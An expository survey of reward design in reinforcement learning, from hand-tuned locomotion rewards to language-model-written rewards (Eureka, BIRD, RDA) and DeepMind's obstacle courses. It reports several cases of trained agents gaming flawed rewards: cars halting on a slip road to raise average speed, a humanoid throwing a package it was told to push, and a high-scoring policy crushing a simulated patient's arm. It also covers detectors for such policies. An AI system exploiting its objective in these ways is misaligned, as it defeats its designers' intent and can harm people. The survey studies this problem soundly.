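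Extra terms might also make runs with different seeds produce more similar gaits, since they give different rewards to gaits that would otherwise earn the same. There is little evidence for this. Jeon and colleagues' direct posture terms barely reduced the variance in return between runs, and return is only a rough measure of similarity because two runs can earn the same return with different gaits.

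Tuning can make behaviour more sensitive to small changes in the reward, because each added weight can affect which gait the robot learns. Dugar, Gadde and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *No More Marching* when they taught Digit, a humanoid robot, to move to a nearby position and face a given direction. With separate terms for position and direction, small changes in the weights often made one term dominate, and the robot would walk to the spot, stop and then turn.

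They replaced the two terms with one measure of distance. The designers imagine a set of points attached to the robot and a matching set at the target, and take the average squared distance between matching points. For small angles, this is approximately:

distance = (position error)² + I × (angle error)²

I is the average squared distance of the points from their centre. If every point is half a metre from the centre, I is 0.25, and facing one radian the wrong way counts about as much as standing half a metre from the target. The reward falls exponentially with the combined distance, so the robot can't earn most of it by getting only the position right. With separate terms of equal weight for position and heading, a robot at the right spot but facing backwards would still earn about half the reward.

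Dugar and colleagues found the spacing of the points much easier to choose than the separate weights. The spacing is still tuned, but it has a physical meaning that a designer can reason about before training. The team also kept terms for posture, foot placement and smooth movement, taken directly from an earlier paper.

A gait that suits one task can be a poor choice for another. Dugar and colleagues note that rewards for following a commanded speed produce steady walking over long distances, but an inefficient march when the robot only has to move a short way. Zhang and colleagues found a more serious problem on stepping stones, where a robot must keep changing pace to land safely. They compared a reward for following a commanded speed with one for being near a target towards the end of the episode, which let the robot choose its own pace. Once gaps made up more than about 40% of the ground,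 policies trained with the speed reward crossed six metres less than 90% of the time, and their success rate fell quickly as the gaps grew. Policies trained with the target reward did far better, but the two versions also used different curricula, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

### Rewards overfitted to one algorithm

Booth and colleagues tested whether a reward that works well with one learning algorithm also works with others. They used a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to be free of hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step.

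A reward in this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The true goal gives 1 point for each step without hunger, whether or not the agent is thirsty. A designer might add a bonus for quenching thirst, because the agent has to drink before it can eat.

Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 such rewards with Q-learning and ranked them by how long the agents went without hunger over all of training. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and ranked the rewards again. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite orders.

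The tau values ranged from 0.04 to 0.12. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.07 means that two randomly chosen rewards keep the same order about 53.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. With one reward, agents spent about 6 steps per episode without hunger at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 47 at 0.8.

They also compared four algorithms on 107 human-written rewards. PPO and A2C, another policy gradient method, produced the most similar rankings of the rewards, with a tau of 0.25. For the other pairs, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. Under one reward, DDQN, a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks, averaged about 46 steps per episode without hunger, while A2C averaged almost none.

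Each reward had only ten runs per setting, and chance differences between runs also lower these correlations, so the figures probably overstate the effect of the settings. But the largest reversals held up when the researchers repeated them with many more runs. The scores cover all of training, so a low score may mean that the agent learned slowly rather than that it ended up with a bad policy.

In the second part of the study, 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them PhD students, worked on the same task for an hour. Each chose an algorithm, its settings and a reward, and could win a bonus if their agent was among the ten best. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average. All but one submitted a reward that differed from the true goal, even though every available algorithm could learn from the true goal alone.

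Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted their reward, meaning that one of their earlier rewards did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One person discarded a reward that led a DDQN agent to spend about 28 steps per episode without hunger, and submitted one that led it to spend 0.2.

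This definition of overfitting is broad. "Clearly better" meant a difference of 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes, an average of only 4 steps per 200-step episode. Someone who tried four rewards also had several chances to meet the definition, since a loss on any one algorithm was enough. The 68% is good evidence that people often settle on rewards that don't carry over to other algorithms, but it doesn't show that their choices were bad for the algorithm they were using.

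The errors in the rewards themselves are more worrying. Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and checked it in all 12 layouts of food and water. For 16 of the 30 people, this policy did worse in at least one layout than the best policy for the true goal. Distance often mattered, as 83% of the rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners but only 47% when they were in opposite corners. A designer who tested only a short route could easily have missed the problem.

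Most participants ranked the four states from worst to best and gave them numbers in that order. One participant gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, because that seemed better than being thirsty. With that reward, the best policy was to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, which earned about 0.3 points per step without the agent ever eating. The bonus that sent the bicycle round in circles involved the same mistake. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up over time.

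A humanoid's reward with 24 terms is much more complex than a grid world's with four numbers, and robot designers spend much more than an hour on it. The extra time might help them catch errors, but they can also make more errors with so many terms. Robotics teams may also worry less about overfitting a reward to one algorithm because many of them use the same one. Sun and colleagues, Dugar and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all trained their robots with PPO.

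Overfitting matters more when researchers compare algorithms. Liu and colleagues treat each limb of a humanoid as a separate agent and report much smoother movement than with ordinary PPO under the same reward table. If they tuned the table while working on their own method, some of that advantage could come from the tuning.

### More capable agents under a flawed reward

A reward that produces good behaviour might produce something else when the agent becomes more capable. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using four simulations: traffic control, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing and the video game Riverraid. None involved a walking robot. They wrote nine flawed rewards, trained agents on them and scored the results with the true reward, which is the one the researchers wanted to maximise. They varied capability mainly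 by changing the number of parameters in the neural networks, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The true goal was a short average journey time, but the reward was based on average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road so that the motorway traffic could keep moving.

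For example, suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and another is about to join. If it merges and all 21 cars travel at 28 metres per second, the average speed is 28. If it stops and the others travel at 30, the average is about 28.6. The flawed reward is therefore higher when the car stops, even though that car never arrives.

Five of the nine flawed rewards led to a lower true reward as the networks grew. In four of those cases the change was abrupt, with a new kind of behaviour appearing at a certain network size, so results from smaller networks would have given little warning. Checking the correlation between the flawed and true rewards would not have helped much either, because it was strongly positive for most of the flawed rewards.

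Of the nine hand-picked rewards, four contained the right quantities with the wrong weights, and only one of these caused true reward to drop as the networks grew. The other five measured the wrong thing or measured it in too few places, and four of them caused a drop. This suggests that a missing or badly chosen term is more dangerous in hand-tuning than a poor weight, although nine examples are too few to establish a rule. A wrong weight also did harm when training ran longer. A Riverraid agent with too small a penalty for jerky movement improved at first, but its true reward fell as training continued.

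Tuning a walking robot's reward by observation therefore tests it only with the network and training time the designers used. A larger network could find a new gait that earns more under the same reward table. Pan and colleagues did not test this on robots, and in some of their results greater capability did no harm. In another version of Riverraid, which rewarded surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks generally flew better and also scored more game points.

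Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their action probabilities with those of a smaller policy that people had already checked. They measured how often a detector gave a bad policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one, which random guessing would do 50% of the time. Some detectors reached almost 89% on one of the five tests, but every detector fell below 60% on at least one.

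## Reward functions written and revised by language models

A language model can do most of the reward tuning that robot designers do by hand. The model writes several reward functions as code, a program trains a policy on each one, and the model revises the best reward function using a summary of how training went. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the system that much of the later work extends.

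### How Eureka works

Eureka gives GPT-4 a short description of the task, such as "to make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and the simulator code that lists the available measurements, such as joint angles and speeds. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions. Eureka trains one policy on each with PPO and scores each policy on the task. For running, the score is how far the humanoid moves forward. GPT-4 then receives the code of the highest-scoring reward with a summary of its training, and writes 16 new versions.

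A search lasts five rounds. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, so each final reward was the best of up to 400.

The summary lists the value of each reward term at intervals during training, because a task score alone doesn't show which term went wrong. GPT-4's prompt includes advice to rescale, rewrite or drop a term whose value hardly changes, and to rescale one that is much larger than the others. When the summary contained only the task score, the average result on nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

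The paper prints one reward for a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation. The first version added the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, so the hand earned more by keeping its fingers away. (Two graduate students made the same kind of sign error in the cabinet experiment.) A revision replaced this term with one that is largest when a fingertip is close to the object. Another revision added an "angular velocity penalty", which applies when the object turns faster than 0.5:

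penalty = 0.2 × exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5))

The penalty is close to 0.2 points just above the threshold but only about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5. The hand therefore loses less by spinning the object faster, although anyone judging by the names of the terms would probably expect it to turn the object slowly. Eureka can keep a term that works contrary to its name because it selects rewards by their results.

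### The reward design problem

Eureka uses two different measures of success. The agent learns from the reward R, but the designer judges the trained policy by a separate score F, often called its fitness. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* states the reward design problem, which dates from 2009, as follows:

R* ∈ arg max E[F(A_M(R))], over all R in 𝓡

As before, A_M(R) is the policy trained in environment M under reward R. 𝓡 is the set of rewards the designer could write, and E is the average over the randomness of training. In Booth and colleagues' grid world, for example, F is the number of steps without hunger, and R is the set of four numbers that a participant chose.

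F can be very sparse, because it only has to rank finished policies. Training directly on F means setting the reward R equal to F, and many simple generic rewards come close to this. The reward design problem instead allows R to be as long and strange as necessary, provided that the resulting policy scores high on F. If the designer cares about smooth movement but leaves it out of F, nothing in the search favors a reward that produces it.

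The average matters because a search can select a reward that merely had a lucky training run. Suppose 16 rewards are equally good, each giving 50% success on average with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between seeds. With one run each, the best of the 16 would score about 68% on average. Eureka trains with each candidate only once during the search, so luck may affect which reward it picks. But Ma and colleagues retrained each final reward five times, which removes most of this bias from their reported results.

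### Eureka's rewards and human-written ones

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks involving ten kinds of robot, comparing its rewards with those written by the researchers who designed the tasks. According to the paper's summary, Eureka's rewards did better on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%.

The 83% appears to include ties, because Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other, or 24 of 29 in total. The 52% comes from a scale on which training on F itself scores 0 and training on the human reward scores 1. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 so that a few very large wins would not dominate the average.

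The comparison is biased in both directions. PPO's settings had been chosen to suit the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka could try hundreds of rewards and select among them using F, the same measure used in the comparison. The human designers may have tried fewer, and may also have wanted things that F didn't measure.

Most of Eureka's rewards correlated weakly with the human ones, and the correlation was lower on harder tasks. On several tasks, Ma and colleagues started the search from the human reward, which produced better results than either the human reward or Eureka alone. They suggest that people generally know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them into a reward.

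### Differences between rewards from the same prompt

Reward functions that a language model writes from the same prompt can vary widely in quality. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round of Eureka on a task in which a robot arm presses a button. All eight rewards ran without errors, but the success rates of the policies trained on them ranged from 0% to 89%.

Wang and colleagues compared the variation between generated rewards with the variation between training runs. In one grid-world puzzle, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points across different generated rewards, but only 0.3 points across training runs. A user who asked for a reward twice could therefore get one agent that nearly always succeeds and another that nearly always fails. In simulated robot control, the randomness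 of training mattered more.

One of the failed rewards gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent walked in circles, much like the bicycle with its progress bonus, and reached the goal only about 5% of the time.

Up to three rounds of revision raised the average success rate on this puzzle from 58.3% to 97.6%. But the revision prompt also listed common mistakes in reward design, which the first prompt did not. Wang and colleagues then added the same list and a full description of the puzzle's code to the first prompt. After they corrected for multiple testing, none of the six comparisons, across three language models and two puzzles, showed a clear benefit from revision. Much of the original gain may have come from better instructions.

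A generated reward can also be worse than no shaping reward. In a puzzle where the agent must avoid lava, agents trained with only the goal reward succeeded 64.4% of the time, compared with 38.2% for agents trained on a reward that a language model wrote in a single attempt.

### Rewards written for a particular terrain

Without information about the terrain, a language model has little basis for writing reward terms about gaps or steps. *E-SDS* (Yalcin, O'Hara and colleagues, 2025) adds this information for a simulated G1 humanoid. 1,000 copies of the robot spend ten seconds on the terrain, and a program converts their sensor readings into statistics such as obstacle density and the proportion of gaps. GPT-5 receives these statistics and an analysis of a video showing the desired movement, then writes two candidate rewards. Three rounds of writing and training take about 99 minutes per terrain.

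Yalcin and colleagues tested E-SDS on gentle bumps, gaps, blocks and stairs, and compared it with a reward made of 13 manually designed terms. Only the E-SDS policy learned to walk down the stairs. The policy trained on the manual reward stood still at the top. A third policy, trained on a reward written without terrain statistics, walked forward and fell repeatedly.

The falling policy nevertheless had the highest exploration score on the stairs, 11.1 compared with 10.9 for the policy that walked down. This score rewards visiting new ground and getting far from the start, which a robot can also do by tumbling. A search that used exploration alone as F would have selected the falling policy.

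The experiment doesn't show how much the terrain statistics helped, because the third policy also lacked the sensors that the E-SDS policy used to detect the terrain. A fairer test would keep the sensors and remove only the statistics from the prompt. According to the abstract, E-SDS reduced the error in following commanded speeds by 51.9% to 82.6% on all terrains, but the paper's figures for stairs show a reduction of about 9%, from 0.727 to 0.663. All the tests were in simulation.

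E-SDS generates a new reward and trains a new policy for every terrain. This makes it close to hand-tuning, even though a language model does the tuning. Automation makes such rewards much easier to create, but it doesn't produce one policy that can handle a path with both stairs and gaps. Yalcin and colleagues acknowledge that the approach does not scale to mixed terrain.

### Six methods under the same conditions

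Researchers have proposed many changes to Eureka's loop, usually testing them on different tasks with different language models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, introduces a benchmark called BIRD that implements 14 methods in a shared program. The paper compares six of them on 21 simulated tasks: ten for a robot arm, five standard control problems such as hopping and swimming, four in which a robot assists a patient, and two in which a humanoid walks or crawls.

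Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards without access to the reference reward, which is the reward supplied with each task. Five of the six methods trained 40 policies per search, with eight candidates in each of five rounds. The sixth, CARD, trained only four per search.

The six methods performed similarly. REvolve was the strongest overall, though it fell behind RDA on the humanoid tasks. REvolve maintains several groups of rewards and combines their members, whereas Eureka revises only the best-performing reward. No other method consistently outperformed another by a statistically clear margin. CARD did worse than the rest, but the gap was smaller than expected given that it had a tenth of the training budget.

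Later rounds brought smaller improvements, probably because they mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms. In a separate test, the researchers had Eureka write 16 candidate reward functions in total and varied how many it wrote per round. The split made little difference on seven of the ten robot-arm tasks. On the other three, writing all 16 at once gave the worst results, so feedback from earlier rounds seems to help when the first attempts haven't already solved the task.

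The search also improved scores without moving the rewards closer to the reference rewards. The researchers compared rewards using a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. On the robot-arm tasks, the generated rewards were already fairly similar to the reference, at a distance of about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of method and task and rose significantly in ten. The distance was almost uncorrelated with the task score.

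### Thirty design choices and two simple recipes

The BIRD researchers next tested 30 individual design choices by adding each one to the methods it could apply to, among Eureka, RDA and CARD. They used nine tasks and five seeds per setting. Only four choices clearly helped:

- judging each candidate by the saved policy that earned the highest return under that candidate's own reward, instead of by the last policy in the run
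- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- using task success as the score for ranking candidates
- including the last four turns of the exchange in the prompt.

Most of the other choices had small or uncertain effects, including several that the researchers had invented. Neither general advice on reward design nor the simulator's source code had a clear benefit. With 30 tests, one apparent success could easily be due to chance, so the evidence is stronger for the general pattern than for any single choice.

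The researchers then modified RDA to create a recipe called ERA-U. RDA uses a vision-language model, which can process images as well as text, to rate videos of each policy, so it never needs the task score. The researchers tried 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks and stopped when one raised the success rate by 21 percentage points over RDA. ERA-U adds five design choices to RDA. For example, the language model describes its plan before writing the code, and the search replaces its current best reward only when a new one beats it. A second recipe, ERA-S, differs from ERA-U only in ranking candidates by the reference reward instead of the video ratings.

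The two recipes, ERA-S and ERA-U, took the top two places when the researchers ranked all the methods by pairwise comparisons across the 21 tasks. They stayed there when every task used in development was excluded. ERA-S clearly beat REvolve, and ERA-U clearly beat RDA. However, older methods had the highest average on seven of the 20 tasks that separated the methods.

It is unclear which choices produced ERA-U's improvement over RDA. The configuration just before ERA-U was only 1 percentage point better than RDA. The final step changed which saved policy the search evaluated, but it also turned off early stopping and increased the number of training runs to 40. The comparison between ERA-U and RDA is still fair, since both used the full budget, but the change in evaluation may not account for most of the improvement.

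### What the scores missed

Higher scores are useful only if they reflect what the designer wanted. Two of the BIRD paper's authors rated 257 video clips for whether the robot completed the task and whether it moved as they would expect. They knew the purpose of the study but not which method had produced each clip. The table compares their ratings of task completion with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A rank correlation of 1 means that the ratings and benchmark scores rank the clips in the same order.

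| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Standard control | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assisting a patient | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The low correlations in the last two rows have different causes. In the assistance tasks, people rated the robot too generously because the video often didn't show whether its tool was touching the right place. In the humanoid tasks, the scores were too high, so all nine policies that scored above 75% of the reference reward could look unnatural, and handwritten hopping and rocking could score about as well.

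One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward contained terms for contact force, so including a quantity in a reward does not guarantee that it stays within safe limits. The same policy scored poorly on a separate reward for human preferences, which the search had not used.

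The raters agreed less about natural movement (correlation 0.54) than about task completion (0.83). Most of the disagreement about movement concerned the robot arms, where it isn't obvious what natural movement looks like. For the humanoid, 70 of 73 ratings were at the bottom of the scale, and the raters reported high confidence in all 73. Other people would probably also see that the humanoid wasn't walking normally.

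### Whether better search brings behaviour closer to the intention

Better search should help when the score captures what the designer wants, as it mostly did on the robot-arm tasks. When the score is slightly higher for the wrong behaviour, a wider search can make the result worse. Suppose a humanoid scores 0.80 by striding and 0.82 by hopping, and one candidate reward in 20 leads it to hop. A search with eight candidates has a 34% chance of finding and choosing the hop. With 40 candidates, the chance rises to 87%.

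The BIRD researchers expect stronger language models to widen the gap between scores and natural behaviour unless designers include naturalness in the score or the feedback, but they did not test this. Their prediction resembles Pan and colleagues' finding that larger networks sometimes earned more of a flawed reward while doing worse on the true goal.

Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic summary with a person's comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. They then showed 20 students videos of the resulting policy and the best policy from the ordinary search, side by side. A large majority preferred the policy trained with human comments, which ran a little slower but more steadily. The ordinary search had scored the humanoid only on moving forward, so it did not favor a steadier gait over a faster one.

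RDA (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*) is designed to get similar guidance without a person. In one task, a humanoid was instructed to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. Eureka's policy threw the package to the target, which counted as success. RDA divides the instruction into steps, and a vision-language model rates how well each policy's video matches each step. It also describes recurring faults, which the next round of rewards is meant to correct. RDA's policy pushed the package as instructed.

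Across four humanoid tasks, RDA followed the instructions more closely than Eureka did, with similar success rates. Lee and colleagues measured this with another vision-language model that watched the videos, and they used only three seeds per task. Some of the improvement could reflect policies that look right to such models. RDA also needs someone to describe in words how the robot should move. The humanoid benchmark had no written instructions, so the researchers wrote their own. Writing instructions is much easier than choosing weights, but designers still have to say, for example, that the robot should push the package and not throw it.

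Video ratings also become less reliable as policies improve. In the BIRD study, a vision-language model's ratings differed from the benchmark scores by about 0.42 on high-scoring policies, almost twice as much as on weaker ones, while human ratings differed by about 0.23 at every level. The benchmark scores are imperfect too, so some of this difference may not be the model's error. The researchers recommend giving the model measurements that a video can't show clearly, such as speed. ERA-U already did this to some extent, but no method they tested, including ERA-U, consistently achieved both success and natural movement on the assistance and humanoid tasks.

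## DeepMind's obstacle courses with one simple reward

Yalcin and colleagues' system wrote a new reward for every terrain. In 2017, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had instead given each simulated body one short reward, mostly for moving forward, and kept it the same while the terrain changed. The bodies learned to run, jump, crouch and turn, although the reward had no terms for the last three.

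Heess, Merel and Wang (2017) explain the motive in DeepMind's announcement of the work, *Producing flexible behaviours in simulated environments*. Winning at Go is easy to define, but a backflip, or even a jump, is hard to describe precisely enough to reward. Hand-crafted objectives can also take a lot of engineering and produce behaviour that is difficult to reuse for another task.

### Three bodies and five kinds of obstacle

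The simplest body, the planar walker, has two legs and moves only within a vertical plane, so it can't fall sideways. The quadruped has four short legs and moves in three dimensions. The humanoid also moves in three dimensions and has 28 degrees of freedom, which are the independent ways its joints and its body as a whole can move.

The courses contained five kinds of obstacle:

- hurdles to jump or climb over
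- gaps in the ground to jump across
- uneven terrain
- walls to walk around, as in a slalom
- platforms above the ground, which the walker could get on top of or crouch under.

A program generated a new course for every episode by drawing obstacles at random within set ranges, so an agent that memorised a fixed sequence of movements would soon hit something. Some courses had one kind of obstacle and others mixed several.

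The policy received measurements of the body's own joints and a profile of the ground. For the planar walker, the profile had 50 equally spaced height readings, from 2 metres behind the body to 8 metres ahead. Platform heights came as a separate set of readings. The quadruped and humanoid had a grid of readings that reached 5.6 metres ahead and 4 metres to each side and was denser near the body. Without these readings, a walker could only have reacted to a gap after stepping into it, however the reward was written.

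### One formula for each body

The planar walker earned this reward at each step:

reward = 10v + 0.5n − |h − 1.2| − 10 (only if h is below 0.3) − 0.1‖u‖²

Here v is the forward speed, h is the height of the torso above the feet, and n runs from 1 when the torso is upright to −1 when it is upside down. The term ‖u‖², the sum of the squared motor commands, penalises effort.

The quadruped's reward had only three terms:

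reward = v + 0.05n − 0.01‖u‖²

Dividing the walker's reward by ten gives the quadruped's three terms plus two terms for height, and doesn't change which policy is best. For both bodies, being upright instead of upside down is worth as much as 0.1 metres per second of extra speed. A quadruped would therefore earn more by running on its back if that made it more than 0.1 metres per second faster with the same effort.

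The humanoid's reward was a little longer:

reward = min(v, 4) − 0.005(v² + w²) − 0.05y² − 0.02‖u‖² + 0.02

In this formula, w is the sideways speed and y is the distance from the centre of the track. The limit was usually 4 metres per second. Below 4, extra forward speed adds more reward than the small speed penalty takes away, but above 4 it only increases the penalty. Leaving effort aside, the best speed on clear ground is therefore exactly 4 metres per second.

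The constant 0.02 is a bonus for not having fallen. Such bonuses can cause trouble even in a short reward. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a simulated two-legged walker with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 points per step. Only the bonus of 1 worked well. With no bonus, the walker tended to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5, it balanced on the spot instead of walking. The DeepMind humanoid's bonus was worth about as much as moving at 2 centimetres per second, so it gave the humanoid little reason to stand still.

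The reward specified only part of the desired behaviour, and the rules for ending an episode specified some of the rest. Heess and colleagues tried one rule that ended the humanoid's episode when its head came within 0.9 metres of its feet, and another that ended it when its head came within 1.1 metres of the ground. Both rules discouraged crawling without adding a term to the reward.

### Why crouching pays

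The table shows the planar walker's reward, without the effort penalty, for four ways of behaving at a platform. The torso stays upright in all four, so n is 1.

| Behaviour | Speed term | Upright term | Height terms | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking at 1 m/s with the torso at 1.2 m | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 10.5 |
| Walking at 1 m/s, crouched to 0.8 m | 10 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 10.1 |
| Standing still because the platform is in the way | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
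| Shuffling at 1 m/s, folded down to 0.2 m | 10 | 0.5 | −11 | −0.5 |

One term of the reward subtracts 0.4 points per step for crouching, so on open ground the walker does better standing up. Under a platform that blocks an upright walker, moving forward in a crouch earns 10.1 points per step, while standing still earns 0.5. Crouching earns more than standing still at any speed above 4 centimetres per second, so the walker learns to crouch despite the penalty.

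By the same numbers, the height term has little control over the gait. If a crouched walk at 0.8 metres were 5 centimetres per second faster than an upright one, it would earn more reward everywhere, with or without platforms. The penalty for going below 0.3 metres is much larger. A walker that low would need to exceed about 1.1 metres per second to earn more than it would by standing still.

Turning works in a similar way for the humanoid. A humanoid running past a wall at 4 metres per second, at 45 degrees to the track and 2 metres from the centre, has a forward speed of 2.83 metres per second. It earns about 2.57 points per step after the penalties for speed and distance from the centre, compared with 0.02 for standing in front of the wall. Leaving the centre line lowers the reward, but by much less than the humanoid gains by getting past the wall.

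These formulas do fairly well on the two tests for a generic reward. Each stays the same from course to course, and the main term rewards progress without specifying a gait. The walker's target height is an exception, since it describes a posture. A designer who tuned the reward by hand for each obstacle might have added bonuses for lifting the feet near a hurdle and lowering the torso near a platform, and would have had to choose the distance at which each bonus applied. Heess and colleagues instead had to design a range of courses on which these skills increased forward progress.

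### Training on many machines

A reward can reinforce crouching only after the walker has tried it, and that took a lot of experience. Heess and colleagues used a version of PPO that spreads the work over many machines. Each worker runs the current policy in its own copy of the simulator and calculates how the policy's parameters should change to raise the return. A central process waits until enough workers have sent their changes, then averages them and applies the result.

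To keep each update small, the algorithm subtracts a penalty that grows with the difference between the old and new action probabilities. It raises the penalty's weight when the policy changes too fast and lowers it when the policy changes very little. If the difference exceeds four times the target, the worker stops changing the policy for that round.

The humanoid's reward has five terms and fits on one line, but the training took a lot of computation. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, puts it at 64 workers running for over 100 hours, or 6,400 CPU hours if each worker was one processor, as he assumes. He was surprised that reinforcement learning could produce these gaits at all, but disappointed by how much experience they required.

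Irpan also compares DeepMind's results with simulated bodies from 2012 that moved roughly as well without any training. A planning method used the simulator to search for good actions in nearly real time. He acknowledges that the comparison is unfair, because a trained policy can't use a simulator when it acts. The comparison still shows that complex movement in simulation was not unique to reinforcement learning.

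### From low hurdles to high ones

Heess and colleagues suggested that varied courses should help partly because obstacles of graded difficulty lead the agent to skills it would not otherwise find.

Suppose an untrained walker clears a low hurdle once in 20 attempts and a high one once in a million. After 10,000 attempts at each, it has cleared the low hurdle about 500 times, which is plenty to learn from, but has probably never cleared the high one. Once it can jump low hurdles reliably, jumping slightly higher takes only a small change, so it is much more likely to clear a medium hurdle than it was at the start.

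To test this, the researchers trained planar walkers on two kinds of hurdle course. One mixed high and low hurdles at random, and the other had hurdles that gradually got higher along the track. During training, they tested each walker on an easy course with low hurdles and a difficult one with high hurdles. The walker trained on the course with gradually higher hurdles improved faster.

The curriculum in this experiment is built into the track. The hurdles get higher along the way, so nobody has to decide when the agent is ready for the next stage. A beginner meets only low hurdles because it can't get past them, while a better walker reaches the higher ones. On the random course, a high hurdle may come first and block everything behind it. If half the hurdles are too high for a beginner, the chance of meeting three suitable ones in a row is only one in eight.

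The result comes from one representative policy for each type of course, so it could partly reflect luck. The comparison also tests only the order of the hurdles, because the random course had low hurdles too. Heess and colleagues thought it obvious that training only on very high hurdles would fail, and they did not report testing this.

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes a system that generates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and trains agents on them. Its simple reward gives points for forward movement and deducts a little for tilting the body and for effort, and 100 points for a fall. The researchers took three courses that POET had generated and solved, one with wide gaps, one with rugged ground and one with high stumps. When they trained new agents directly on these courses, the agents walked to the first difficult obstacle and froze. The best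 scores from five runs on each course were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, and a score of 230 counted as success.

Freezing is a sensible policy for a beginner under this reward. Suppose the rest of the course is worth 250 points to an agent that can finish it. Attempting a gap is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 100/350, or about 29%. An agent that clears a wide gap one time in a hundred does better by stopping, and once it stops, it gets no more practice. A narrow gap that it clears half the time is worth attempting straight away.

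Raising the difficulty gradually did not always work. The researchers also built a fixed curriculum for each target course, which began on flat ground and raised the obstacle settings a little whenever the agent scored 200. With as much training as POET had used, agents often reached the easier targets but failed to reach the harder ones. POET trains many agents on many courses at once and regularly tries each agent on the other courses, so a skill learned on one course can replace a worse habit on another. The comparison favours POET, however, because all the targets were courses that POET had already solved.

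One of these transfers shows how training on harder ground can improve an agent's behaviour on easy ground. An agent on a flat course learned to move forward in a kneeling posture. POET copied it to a course with small stumps, where it often tripped. After several hundred more rounds of training, it learned to stand up and jump over the stumps. POET then copied the standing agent back to the flat course, where further training improved its gait. It eventually scored 349 there, compared with 309 for the kneeling gait. When the researchers turned off transfers and trained the kneeling agent for another 3,000 rounds on flat ground, its gait did not change substantially, even though the same reward gave the standing gait a higher score.

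### Fragile and robust gaits on varied ground

The other proposed reason is that variety widens the difference in return between fragile and robust behaviour. A gait that works only on flat ground may earn as much there as one that works anywhere, or slightly more, but it earns less on varied ground.

For example, suppose a walker could learn two gaits. In a low gait, the feet barely leave the ground, which saves effort. In a high-stepping gait, the knees lift at each step. The returns are invented:

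| Course | Low gait | High-stepping gait |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1,000 | 980 |
| Low hurdles | 200 | 900 |
| Rubble | 300 | 850 |
| Average of the three | 500 | 910 |

With the same reward, the low gait is better by 20 points on the flat course alone, but the high-stepping gait is better by 410 points over an equal mixture of all three courses.

A larger difference between the gaits is also easier to detect during training. If chance makes the return vary by about 100 points from one episode to the next on the same course, an algorithm would need about 200 episodes with each gait to detect a 20-point difference with reasonable confidence (two standard errors). It would need only about four with each to detect the 410-point difference, even allowing for the extra variation between courses. On a flat course, the algorithm could therefore end up with either gait largely by chance, while on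 the mixture it would quickly learn which gait earns more.

Variety helps only if it includes conditions in which the unwanted behaviour earns less reward. If the designers had varied only the colour of the ground, both columns of the table would have stayed the same from course to course. Variety also doesn't favour either of two gaits, such as striding and skipping, if they cope equally well with everything in training. Similarly, varied levels can leave an agent's goal ambiguous if two different goals earn the same reward in all of them.

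### Tests on slippery, rough and sloping ground

To test robustness, Heess and colleagues trained planar walkers and quadrupeds either on flat ground or on hurdles. They then changed the ground's friction, added rubble, altered the strength of the motors or tilted the ground, without giving the policies direct information about these changes. Policies trained on hurdles tended to do better, notably so in some cases.

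This is a more demanding test than another set of hurdles, since neither group had trained under the altered conditions, but the evidence is fairly weak. The researchers compared representative policies, so the results don't show how much robustness varies between seeds. The advantage was not large in every condition. Some of it could also come from a single habit, since a walker that has learned to lift its feet over hurdles will probably trip less on rubble too, without being more robust in general.

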